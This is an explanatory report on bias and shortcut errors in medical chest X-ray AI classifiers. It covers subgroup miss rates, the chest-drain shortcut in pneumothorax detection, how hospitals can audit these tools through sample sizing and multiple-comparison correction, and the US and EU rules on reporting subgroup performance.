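| Patients | Abnormal X-rays | Wrongly cleared | Share of abnormal X-rays missed | Share of cleared X-rays that were abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital patients, Denmark | 1,100 | 10 | 0.9% | 7.7% |
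| Hospital patients, Netherlands | 225 | 18 | 8.0% | 2.0% |
| Visa applicants, United Arab Emirates | 19,632 | 749 | 3.8% | 0.08% |
| General population, India | 3,033 | 1,011 | 33.3% | 0.1% |

The Indian system missed a third of the abnormal X-rays, but because hardly anyone was ill, 99.9% of its normal results were still correct. The Danish system missed fewer than 1% of abnormal X-rays, yet one in 13 of its normal results was wrong. A hospital that judged the systems only by how often their normal results were correct would prefer the Indian one. This measure can also mislead when comparing patient groups, as with young and old patients on MIMIC-CXR.

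Vasilev and colleagues conclude that these systems are ready for clinical practice, which goes further than their evidence. Only two of the 11 studies they reviewed were prospective. The review reports that in the larger one, by the review's lead author, the software caught 99.9% of abnormal X-rays and raised no false alarms. Those figures assume that all 260,058 X-rays the software passed to a radiologist were abnormal. That would be 45% of a screening population, but the review gives the usual share as 1% to 20%. It is more useful to know that 290 of the 315,491 X-rays the software cleared were abnormal, or about one in 1,100. The review compares hospital patients with the general population, but an average over either population can hide a group in which the software misses many more abnormal X-rays. Nash and colleagues note that some studies have found lower sensitivity in ethnic minorities.

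### The pneumothorax that nobody has treated yet

A patient with a faint pneumothorax might have one X-ray on arrival, with no drain, and another after treatment has begun, with a drain in place. A classifier that relies on drains, like the one in the earlier worked example, misses the pneumothorax on the first X-ray, when a diagnosis would lead to treatment, and detects it only on the second, when the doctors already know about it. Missing it before treatment is dangerous because an untreated pneumothorax can grow until it presses on the heart and the other lung.

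The harm depends on how the classifier is used. If its scores sort the reading queue, treated patients move ahead of untreated ones. A doctor working without a radiologist may see an untreated patient's low score and look no further. After treatment, the shortcut causes the opposite error: a lung that has already re-expanded gets a high score, which could lead a doctor to leave the drain in longer than necessary.

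Average performance can hide these errors. Suppose that 80% of the pneumothorax images in a test set show a drain, and that a classifier detects the pneumothorax in 95% of those images and 60% of the rest (invented rates). A hospital buying the classifier would see an overall detection rate of 88%, but the rate would be only 60% for patients without a drain, who are the ones who need the software.

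At least one marketed product seems to do better. Damar and Yaman (2026), in *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence*, tested hChestXR, a Turkish product, on 920 emergency patients who had a CT scan within four hours of their X-ray. hChestXR detected 59 of 65 pneumothoraces, with two false alarms. An emergency physician who read the same images without knowing the patients' history detected 33. The researchers excluded anyone who had a chest tube inserted between the X-ray and the scan, and probably few of the other patients had one when they arrived. The study didn't record chest tubes, so this evidence is indirect, but a product that relied heavily on them to detect pneumothorax should have done much worse.

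### What is known about marketed products

Most classifiers trained on MIMIC-CXR are research models. The makers of marketed products give brief descriptions of their training data, such as more than 300,000 X-rays for hChestXR and about 4 million for an unnamed competitor. These descriptions don't mention MIMIC-CXR, but they don't contain enough detail to rule it out. A product trained on images that radiologists annotated by hand should not have the labelling program's errors, but it could still learn the drain shortcut. The gaps measured on MIMIC-CXR are therefore a reason to test marketed products, but they are a poor estimate of the gaps in those products.

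#### Projection and hospital

*Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography* (Ardalı Düzgün, Taşçı and colleagues, 2026) compared two commercial tools on 1,707 X-rays from a hospital in Ankara. It counted only abnormalities that CT confirmed and that radiologists could see on the X-ray.

| Effusions detected | PA images | Portable AP images |
|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 85.6% | 82.6% |
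| Tool B | 72.3% | 44.7% |

Portable images are harder to read, and both tools had lower specificity on them for cloudy areas in the lungs. But tool A analyzed the same images, so poor image quality can't fully explain tool B's drop. The drop also doesn't look like the usual projection shortcut, because a classifier that had learned to associate bedside imaging with illness would give AP images higher scores and detect more effusions. Tool B may have learned too little from such images. Whatever the cause, the affected patients are often too ill to stand.

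A tool's performance can also vary between hospitals. In *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, Basar, Seker and colleagues (2026) tested hChestXR at three Turkish hospitals and one in Bulgaria, again with CT as the reference. At the same threshold, it detected 69% to 91% of effusions, depending on the hospital. One hospital had only 13 effusions, so chance may account for some of the range. Basar and colleagues warn against using a negative result on its own to exclude disease.

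#### Age, sex and support devices

The clearest result on age comes from testing a tool made for adults on children. In *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis*, Agarwal, Rau and colleagues (2025) ran Lunit INSIGHT CXR, which was trained on 262,445 X-rays of adults, on 958 children at a hospital in Freiburg. It detected a similar share of ill children at ages 2 to 6 (88.1%) and 7 to 14 (86.2%), but it raised a false alarm for 26% of healthy children in the younger group and about 10% in the older group. One likely reason is the thymus, a gland that is large in small children and can look like an enlarged heart.

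Raising the threshold from 15 to 44.5 for all the children cut false alarms from 17.7% to 7.6% but lowered detection from 87.5% to 80.0%. The team chose and tested the new threshold on the same children, so the gain may be smaller in other children.

There is little evidence on adults broken down by age or sex. Damar and Yaman skipped subgroup analyses because they had too few cases, and Yoshida and colleagues report no results by age or sex. *Educational insights of artificial intelligence assisted chest radiograph interpretation* (Tugwell-Allsup, England and Owen, 2025) shows images in which a commercial tool mistook breast or nipple shadows for disease. The same tool was not misled by heart monitor leads or the wires that close a breastbone after surgery. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often the tool makes such mistakes.

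#### Former miners in southern Africa

Software is most likely to read chest X-rays without a radiologist in tuberculosis screening, where the World Health Organization conditionally recommends it in place of human readers. Former gold miners' X-rays are hard to read correctly because many of these miners have silicosis, lung scarring from silica dust that can hide tuberculosis or look like it. A wrong reading can deprive them of compensation as well as treatment. Under South African law, they receive compensation whenever a doctor diagnoses silicosis, and more if they also have tuberculosis.

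Ehrlich, Barker and colleagues (2022), in *Accuracy of Computer-Aided Detection of Occupational Lung Disease*, compared two commercial systems with specialists' readings of 501 miners' X-rays. With thresholds set to catch 90% of cases of old or active tuberculosis, one system correctly cleared 72% to 73% of the other miners and the second cleared 60% to 67%, depending on which specialist's readings were used for comparison. The WHO's minimum for triage is 70%. Neither age nor years of service affected how well the systems agreed with the specialists.

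Terespolsky, Yassi and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for Local AI Development*, report that systems with AUROCs above 0.90 for separating diseased from normal images reached at most 0.81 for identifying tuberculosis alone among miners who had tuberculosis, another disease or both. In a general South African population, several systems did considerably worse on people over 55 and on those who had previously had tuberculosis. Old scars are a plausible reason in both groups.

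Terespolsky and colleagues also compared three models for detecting lung nodules on a public dataset. The most accurate model, at 95%, focused on a letter "J" in the corner of the example image, while one with 80% accuracy focused on the nodule. A buyer who compared only the accuracies would choose the model that had apparently learned a shortcut.

### Harm observed and harm inferred

None of these product studies followed a patient from a subgroup error to an injury. The error rates come from stored images, and the experiments on readers took place where no patient could be hurt. The lack of documented injuries is weak reassurance, because hospitals have had few ways to record such cases. ECRI, a patient safety organisation, opened its reporting network to AI errors only in August 2026, according to *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors* (Taylor, 2026).

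The best-documented harm in this literature comes from findings that human readers missed. In one case from Tugwell-Allsup and colleagues, a radiologist reported the X-ray of a 62-year-old man with a history of smoking as normal. Nearly four years later, a CT scan found stage IV lung cancer in his right lower lobe. When the researchers ran an AI tool on the original X-ray, it marked a suspected nodule in that lobe.

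### Could AI reduce the disparities that already exist?

The case for AI starts from errors like that one. *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* describes software that compared 25,104 X-rays with the radiologists' finished reports. The software flagged 5,289 discrepancies, and two rounds of human review found that 35 were clinically relevant misses, including six pneumothoraces. In *Impact of AI Assistance in Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs*, AI assistance narrowed the differences between readers and helped junior ones most, so a patient's diagnosis depended less on who read the X-ray. Without software, a former miner in a rural area may not get an X-ray read at all.

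A tool that misses more disease in one patient group than in another can still narrow the gap in care if it works as a true second reader. Suppose doctors miss 40% of disease in one group and 30% in another, and the software misses 25% and 19%. If their errors are independent and someone follows up every finding by either, together they miss 10% of disease in the first group and 5.7% in the second. The gap falls from 10 percentage points to about 4, although the first group's relative disadvantage grows.

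The assumption of independent errors is plausible. In the emergency patients studied by Damar and Yaman, the software missed 37% of nodules and masses and the physician missed 67%. If their errors were independent, both would have missed 25%, close to the 22% observed. But the physician never saw the software's answers. When doctors see the output before deciding, their errors become more like the software's, and much of the benefit can disappear.

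No result here shows that AI has narrowed a gap between patient groups in practice. Yang and colleagues found wider gaps for CheXzero than for radiologists, which suggests that AI could widen them. But their study compared the model with radiologists, and the outcome for patients depends on what radiologists do with a model's help.

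## What should hospitals and regulators check before and after deployment?

Before relying on a classifier, hospitals should test it on their own X-rays and compare its errors across patient groups and image types at the threshold they intend to use. Much of this work falls to hospitals because the main US guidance on subgroup testing is still a non-binding draft, the EU's AI requirements for medical devices don't apply until August 2028, and few makers publish error rates by group.

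A local audit has five steps, and hospitals usually lack some of the data for each:

| Step | What it needs | What is often missing |
|---|---|---|
| Collect a sample | X-rays with diagnoses that don't depend on the classifier | Radiologists' time |
| Fix the threshold | The maker's setting, or the raw scores | Access to the scores |
| Compare error rates | Each patient's age, sex and race, the projection, any support devices | Race for many patients, and any record of tubes |
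| Test suspected shortcuts | Cases in which the shortcut points to the wrong answer | Enough untreated patients |
| Monitor | New samples and notice of software updates | Readings by radiologists who haven't seen the output |

### A sample with trustworthy labels

The sample should consist of recent X-rays from the hospital, with one image per patient, because repeated images can make chance gaps look significant.

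Labels extracted from reports are too often wrong to serve as the standard. It is better to have two or more radiologists read each image independently, without seeing the classifier's output, because readers tend to follow it. A same-day CT scan is more reliable still, but doctors order them mainly for sicker or more puzzling patients, so a sample of only scanned patients isn't typical.

The US Food and Drug Administration, in its 2025 draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, asks device makers to describe what information the clinicians had when they set the reference diagnoses, whether they worked independently and how much they disagreed. The agency also says test images should generally come from hospitals that didn't supply the training data.

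The number of abnormal X-rays from the smallest patient group limits what an audit can find. If 20% of X-rays are abnormal and a group makes up 10% of patients, 5,000 X-rays contain only about 100 abnormal cases from that group. A hospital can save time by searching old reports for abnormal cases, but this leaves out disease that the original radiologist overlooked, so the classifier's miss rate will probably look too low.

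### Fixing the threshold first

A hospital should choose the classifier's decision threshold before comparing error rates between patient groups. Otherwise someone could, even unintentionally, pick the one that makes the gap look smallest. If staff want to change the manufacturer's threshold, they should choose the new one on part of the sample and measure errors on the rest.

A classifier can miss far more disease at a new hospital even at the same threshold, so keeping the maker's setting is not automatically safe. The FDA draft recommends that makers report subgroup results for every threshold a customer can select. Physics World's *AI algorithms in radiology* describes advice in the journal *Radiology* from Paul Yi and colleagues, who also want companies to disclose their thresholds.

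### How many patients a comparison needs

If a classifier misses a share *p* of *n* abnormal cases, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups with miss rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, at the usual 5% significance level, an audit needs roughly this many abnormal cases in each group:

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

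| Abnormal cases per group | Margin of error on a 20% miss rate | Difference detected four times in five |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 points | 19% against 36% |
| 300 | 4.5 points | 19% against 29% |
| 750 | 3 points | 19% against 25% |
| 1,000 | 2.5 points | 19% against 24% |

The third row is the gap between White and Black patients that Glocker and colleagues measured on MIMIC-CXR. With 100 abnormal cases per group, an audit would detect this gap less than one time in five, so a non-significant result from a small audit is not evidence of equal performance. A classifier that misses none of 20 abnormal cases could still have a true miss rate of 16%.

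It makes more sense to decide beforehand how large a gap between patient groups would be unacceptable, and to treat the question as open until the confidence interval excludes a gap that large. Hospitals can also combine their results, but they should first compare groups within each hospital, because differences between hospitals can look like differences between patient groups.

Sutariya and Petersen warn against comparing groups by F1 score or by the area under the precision-recall curve, since both depend on prevalence. The usual measure of calibration error tends to be larger in small samples, so the classifier can look worse calibrated for a minority group when it isn't.

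### Testing many groups at once

An audit that makes 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" gap even if no real gaps exist. Sutariya and Petersen built their toolbox, meval, partly to deal with this problem. It needs only a table of scores, correct diagnoses and patient data, so a hospital can use it without access to the model.

The toolbox applies the Holm–Bonferroni correction. It sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/*m*, the second with 0.05/(*m* − 1), and so on, stopping at the first value that exceeds its threshold. If five comparisons give 0.004, 0.011, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.30, the first two pass because they are below 0.01 and 0.0125. The third exceeds 0.0167, so only two gaps count as significant, although four of the values are below 0.05.

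Correcting for multiple comparisons increases the number of abnormal cases needed. With ten comparisons, the strictest cut-off is 0.005, and detecting a difference between rates of 19% and 25% at that level takes about 1,260 abnormal cases per group instead of 750. Making fewer comparisons reduces this requirement. Two sexes, four age bands and five racial groups form 40 combinations, or 780 possible pairs. Instead of testing every pair, the toolbox tests each combination once, against patients who differ from it on every attribute. For example, it compares women under 25 with men aged 25 or over.

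Comparing only young women with older men keeps the number of tests down, but it can't show whether a gap comes from age or sex. A hospital that finds a gap also needs to examine age and sex separately. It should list the groups it cares about before the audit, because picking the groups with the most striking results afterwards and then testing them invalidates the correction for multiple tests.

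The toolbox's MIMIC-CXR example shows how quickly a large dataset shrinks. After Sutariya and Petersen kept only frontal images and one per patient, 41,168 remained, and they aimed for just 35 test images of each label in each of five racial groups. They found a racial gap in wrongly cleared patients using about 300 abnormal images per group. They found no significant gap in AUROC, but with only about 35 healthy patients per group, each AUROC had a margin of error of roughly 0.09, so they could have missed a sizeable difference.

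### Projection, devices and suspected shortcuts

Projection is usually on record in the image file, so there is little reason to leave it out of an audit. For the enlarged-heart classifier that Bissoto and colleagues trained on CheXpert Plus, it mattered more than sex:

| Group | Enlarged hearts detected (%) | False alarms (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PA images | 59 | 7 |
| AP images | 46 | 6 |
| Men | 48 | 6 |
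| Women | 46 | 7 |
| White patients | 43 | 6 |
| Black patients | 60 | 11 |

The racial difference is in the opposite direction from the one in the "no finding" results on MIMIC-CXR, so an audit of one finding can't replace an audit of another.

A single yes-or-no record of support devices is too crude, because pacemakers and drains can affect different findings and need separate tests. To check whether a classifier uses chest drains as a shortcut for detecting pneumothorax, someone has to mark which X-rays show a drain. The hospital can then compare pneumothorax detection with and without a drain, and count false alarms in patients whose lung has re-expanded but who still have a drain in place.

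A hospital would need about 5,000 X-rays to find 100 that show an untreated pneumothorax, assuming MIMIC-CXR's rate of pneumothorax (4.1%) and that half of those patients have a drain, as in CheXpert. If the classifier does worse on the untreated patients, the hospital has a problem whether or not the drain is the cause. The hospital can test a cue's effect more directly by editing the images, for instance by covering the letter that marks the patient's side, if the software accepts edited images. Clustering can suggest cues that nobody thought to label, but the hospital then has to test those too.

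### Should each group have its own threshold?

If an audit finds a gap, the quickest remedy is to set a separate threshold for each group. This looks well suited to the racial gap in "no finding" errors on MIMIC-CXR, because Glocker and colleagues' classifier separated ill from healthy patients about equally well in both groups. The first row below gives the error rates they measured. The other rows estimate the effect of requiring a higher "no finding" score to clear a patient, assuming bell-shaped scores with equal spread.

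| Who needs a higher score to be cleared | Ill, wrongly cleared (%): White / Black | Healthy, not cleared (%): White / Black |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 19 / 25 | 25 / 20 |
| Black patients only | 19 / 19 | 25 / 26 |
| Everyone | 14 / 19 | 32 / 26 |

Separate thresholds for Black and White patients would nearly equalise the rates of missed illness and false alarms. Among 1,000 Black patients, 200 of them ill, the classifier would miss 12 fewer ill patients and raise about 50 more false alarms. Using the Black patients' threshold for everyone would find as many ill Black patients without using race, but it would leave a gap of 5 percentage points between the groups and add false alarms for White patients.

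Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues see deep flaws in setting a separate threshold for each patient group. Small groups have too few cases to set one accurately, and each added attribute multiplies the number of thresholds, so two sexes, five age bands and five racial groups need 50. How people describe their own race can also change with their age or circumstances. Separate thresholds alone can equalise both false-positive and false-negative rates only if the groups' ROC curves meet at a suitable point. Otherwise the hospital would have to randomise some results and deliberately serve one group worse.

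The same researchers also make the best argument for the opposing view. They say underdiagnosis rates should be equal even when disease is rarer in one group, because a patient whose disease is missed is at a disadvantage whatever the statistical explanation.

These objections carry less weight for age than for race. Hospitals know every patient's age, a few broad age bands would be enough, and the gaps are larger. But classifiers are also worse at distinguishing ill from healthy patients among the old, and changing the threshold can't fix that. Race is often missing from the record when the X-ray arrives, and most of the "no finding" gap disappeared when Glocker and colleagues matched patients by age and disease. A racial threshold would then be a proxy for age and disease, and would treat a 70-year-old Black patient like a typical member of a younger group. It seems better to improve detection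 of the diseases the classifier misses, and to use racial thresholds only for gaps that persist among similar patients and that a radiologist has confirmed are not label errors.

### After deployment

Error rates take too long to measure for them to serve as an alarm. With the proportions used earlier, a hospital that takes 20,000 chest X-rays a year sees about 400 abnormal cases from a group that makes up 10% of its patients, so it would need nearly two years to collect 750.

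The share of X-rays that the classifier marks as abnormal is a quicker signal, because staff can calculate it without waiting for confirmed diagnoses. They can track it every week by age group, projection and scanner, and investigate sudden changes. This won't reveal a bias that has been there from the start. To detect that kind of bias, radiologists need to read a random sample of X-rays at regular intervals without seeing the classifier's output. The sample needs to include X-rays that the classifier cleared, because these contain all the cases it missed.

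Hospitals should repeat the original audit after each software update, which takes little extra work because the labels already exist. The FDA explains in its final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), how makers can get planned changes authorised in advance. A product may therefore change without a new review, and the hospital needs to know when it does. The hospital should also keep the audit images private so that no later version can be trained on them.

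### What the rules require

| Document | Status in December 2026 | Subgroups |
|---|---|---|
| FDA draft on AI devices | Not final, not binding | Recommends results by patient group, hospital and equipment |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | In force | Requires clinical evidence for the intended patients, but no set table of error rates by group |
| EU AI Act | Applies to high-risk AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028 | Requires checks of the data for bias and, where appropriate, information on performance for specific groups |
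| TRIPOD+AI | Voluntary reporting standard | Asks researchers to report performance in key subgroups |
| PROBAST+AI | Voluntary appraisal tool | Helps readers judge whether a study's design or data distort its results |

The FDA draft is the most specific. It lists sex, age, race, ethnicity and disease severity as suitable subgroups, recommends confidence intervals for all results, and suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites "may be appropriate" for validation. Its list of relevant imaging conditions includes whether the patient was standing and whether the image came from intensive care, but not drains or other treatment devices. The two listed conditions account for much of why projection matters. A manufacturer without data on race can explain why the data are missing and justify proceeding without them.

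The draft has moved slowly. *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put the final version on the agency's lower-priority list, but *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that it is now among the top priorities for fiscal 2027. FDA guidance gives recommendations even when final, so this won't by itself create the mandatory fairness check that Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues called for in 2021. The agency is at an earlier stage with models that write text, such as drafts of X-ray reports. In August, the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper to ask how it should evaluate and monitor generative AI devices.

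The EU's Digital Omnibus, which amends the AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. It postponed the Act's high-risk requirements to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, and to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, according to CMS, another law firm. Team-NB, an association of the bodies that certify medical devices, confirms that the Act's requirements will apply to these devices directly.

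According to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*, the European Commission has proposed a revision of medical device law that would exempt medical devices from the AI Act's high-risk requirements unless the Commission adopts a further act to apply them. Hospitals and makers therefore can't be sure that subgroup information will be required from 2028.

The Omnibus may make audits by ethnicity easier because it extends the legal basis in EU data protection law for some processing of personal data to detect bias (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). This extension can't help where hospitals never recorded ethnicity.

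TRIPOD+AI and PROBAST+AI apply to research papers, not to products. "Bias" also has different meanings in this field. In PROBAST+AI, it mainly refers to flaws that make a study's estimates wrong, so a sound study can accurately measure a very unfair classifier.

### What makers disclose

Radiology accounts for 1,094 of the 1,430 AI devices the FDA cleared from 1995 to 2025, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*. Public information about most of them is limited. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* examined 692 devices from 1995 to 2023. Only 3.6% of the approvals reported study participants' race or ethnicity, 18.4% reported their age, and 0.9% reported any socioeconomic data. Fewer than half provided detailed results of performance studies.

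This review found that makers reported participants' ages for fewer than 19% of devices. Bissoto and colleagues cite that figure as the share that report on age subgroups, but a maker can report ages without giving separate error rates for young and old patients. The share of devices with results disclosed by age or race could be even lower.

Another analysis, by Siontis and colleagues, covered devices with a clinical performance study. According to RAPS (2025), a society for regulatory professionals, information on sex subgroups was available for 28.7% of these studies and on age subgroups for 23.2%. Contemporary Pediatrics' *Pediatric AI devices remain rare, face longer FDA review* (2026) reports that nearly 60% of devices' official statements of purpose don't mention patients' ages. This matters because software trained on adults can raise many false alarms in small children.

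Published studies often don't supply the subgroup results that hospitals and regulators need. Shannon Walston and colleagues reviewed 545 studies of 252 commercial radiology products for *European Radiology*, according to Osaka Metropolitan University's *Check for copycat bias in medical AI* (2026). Only 77 studies, covering 52 products, gave both demographic details and results by subgroup, and such reporting has not become more common. Among the datasets used to test tuberculosis software, 67% were at risk of being too small to compare the sexes. So even if every maker published its subgroup results, many of the comparisons would be inconclusive.

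Hospitals can ask for more than regulators do. *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias* (Runquist, 2026) offers hospital leaders an equity checklist to use before buying, template contract clauses, and criteria for when a model may keep race as a variable. It comes as the US government is narrowing its requirements and hospitals are adopting AI faster than they can build ways to detect inequity. The article's recommendations are proposals based on existing frameworks, and their evidence comes mostly from bias against Black patients.

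The most useful contract clauses for a chest X-ray classifier would secure access to raw scores; error rates by age, sex, race and projection at the threshold in use; separate results for pneumothorax without a drain; and advance notice of updates. A large hospital group can insist on these terms. Small hospitals have less bargaining power and too few patients to check the results on their own. Runquist proposes a tiered approach for them. They could also share one test set and one group of readers, which would cost each hospital less than a separate audit and provide more cases from small patient groups.
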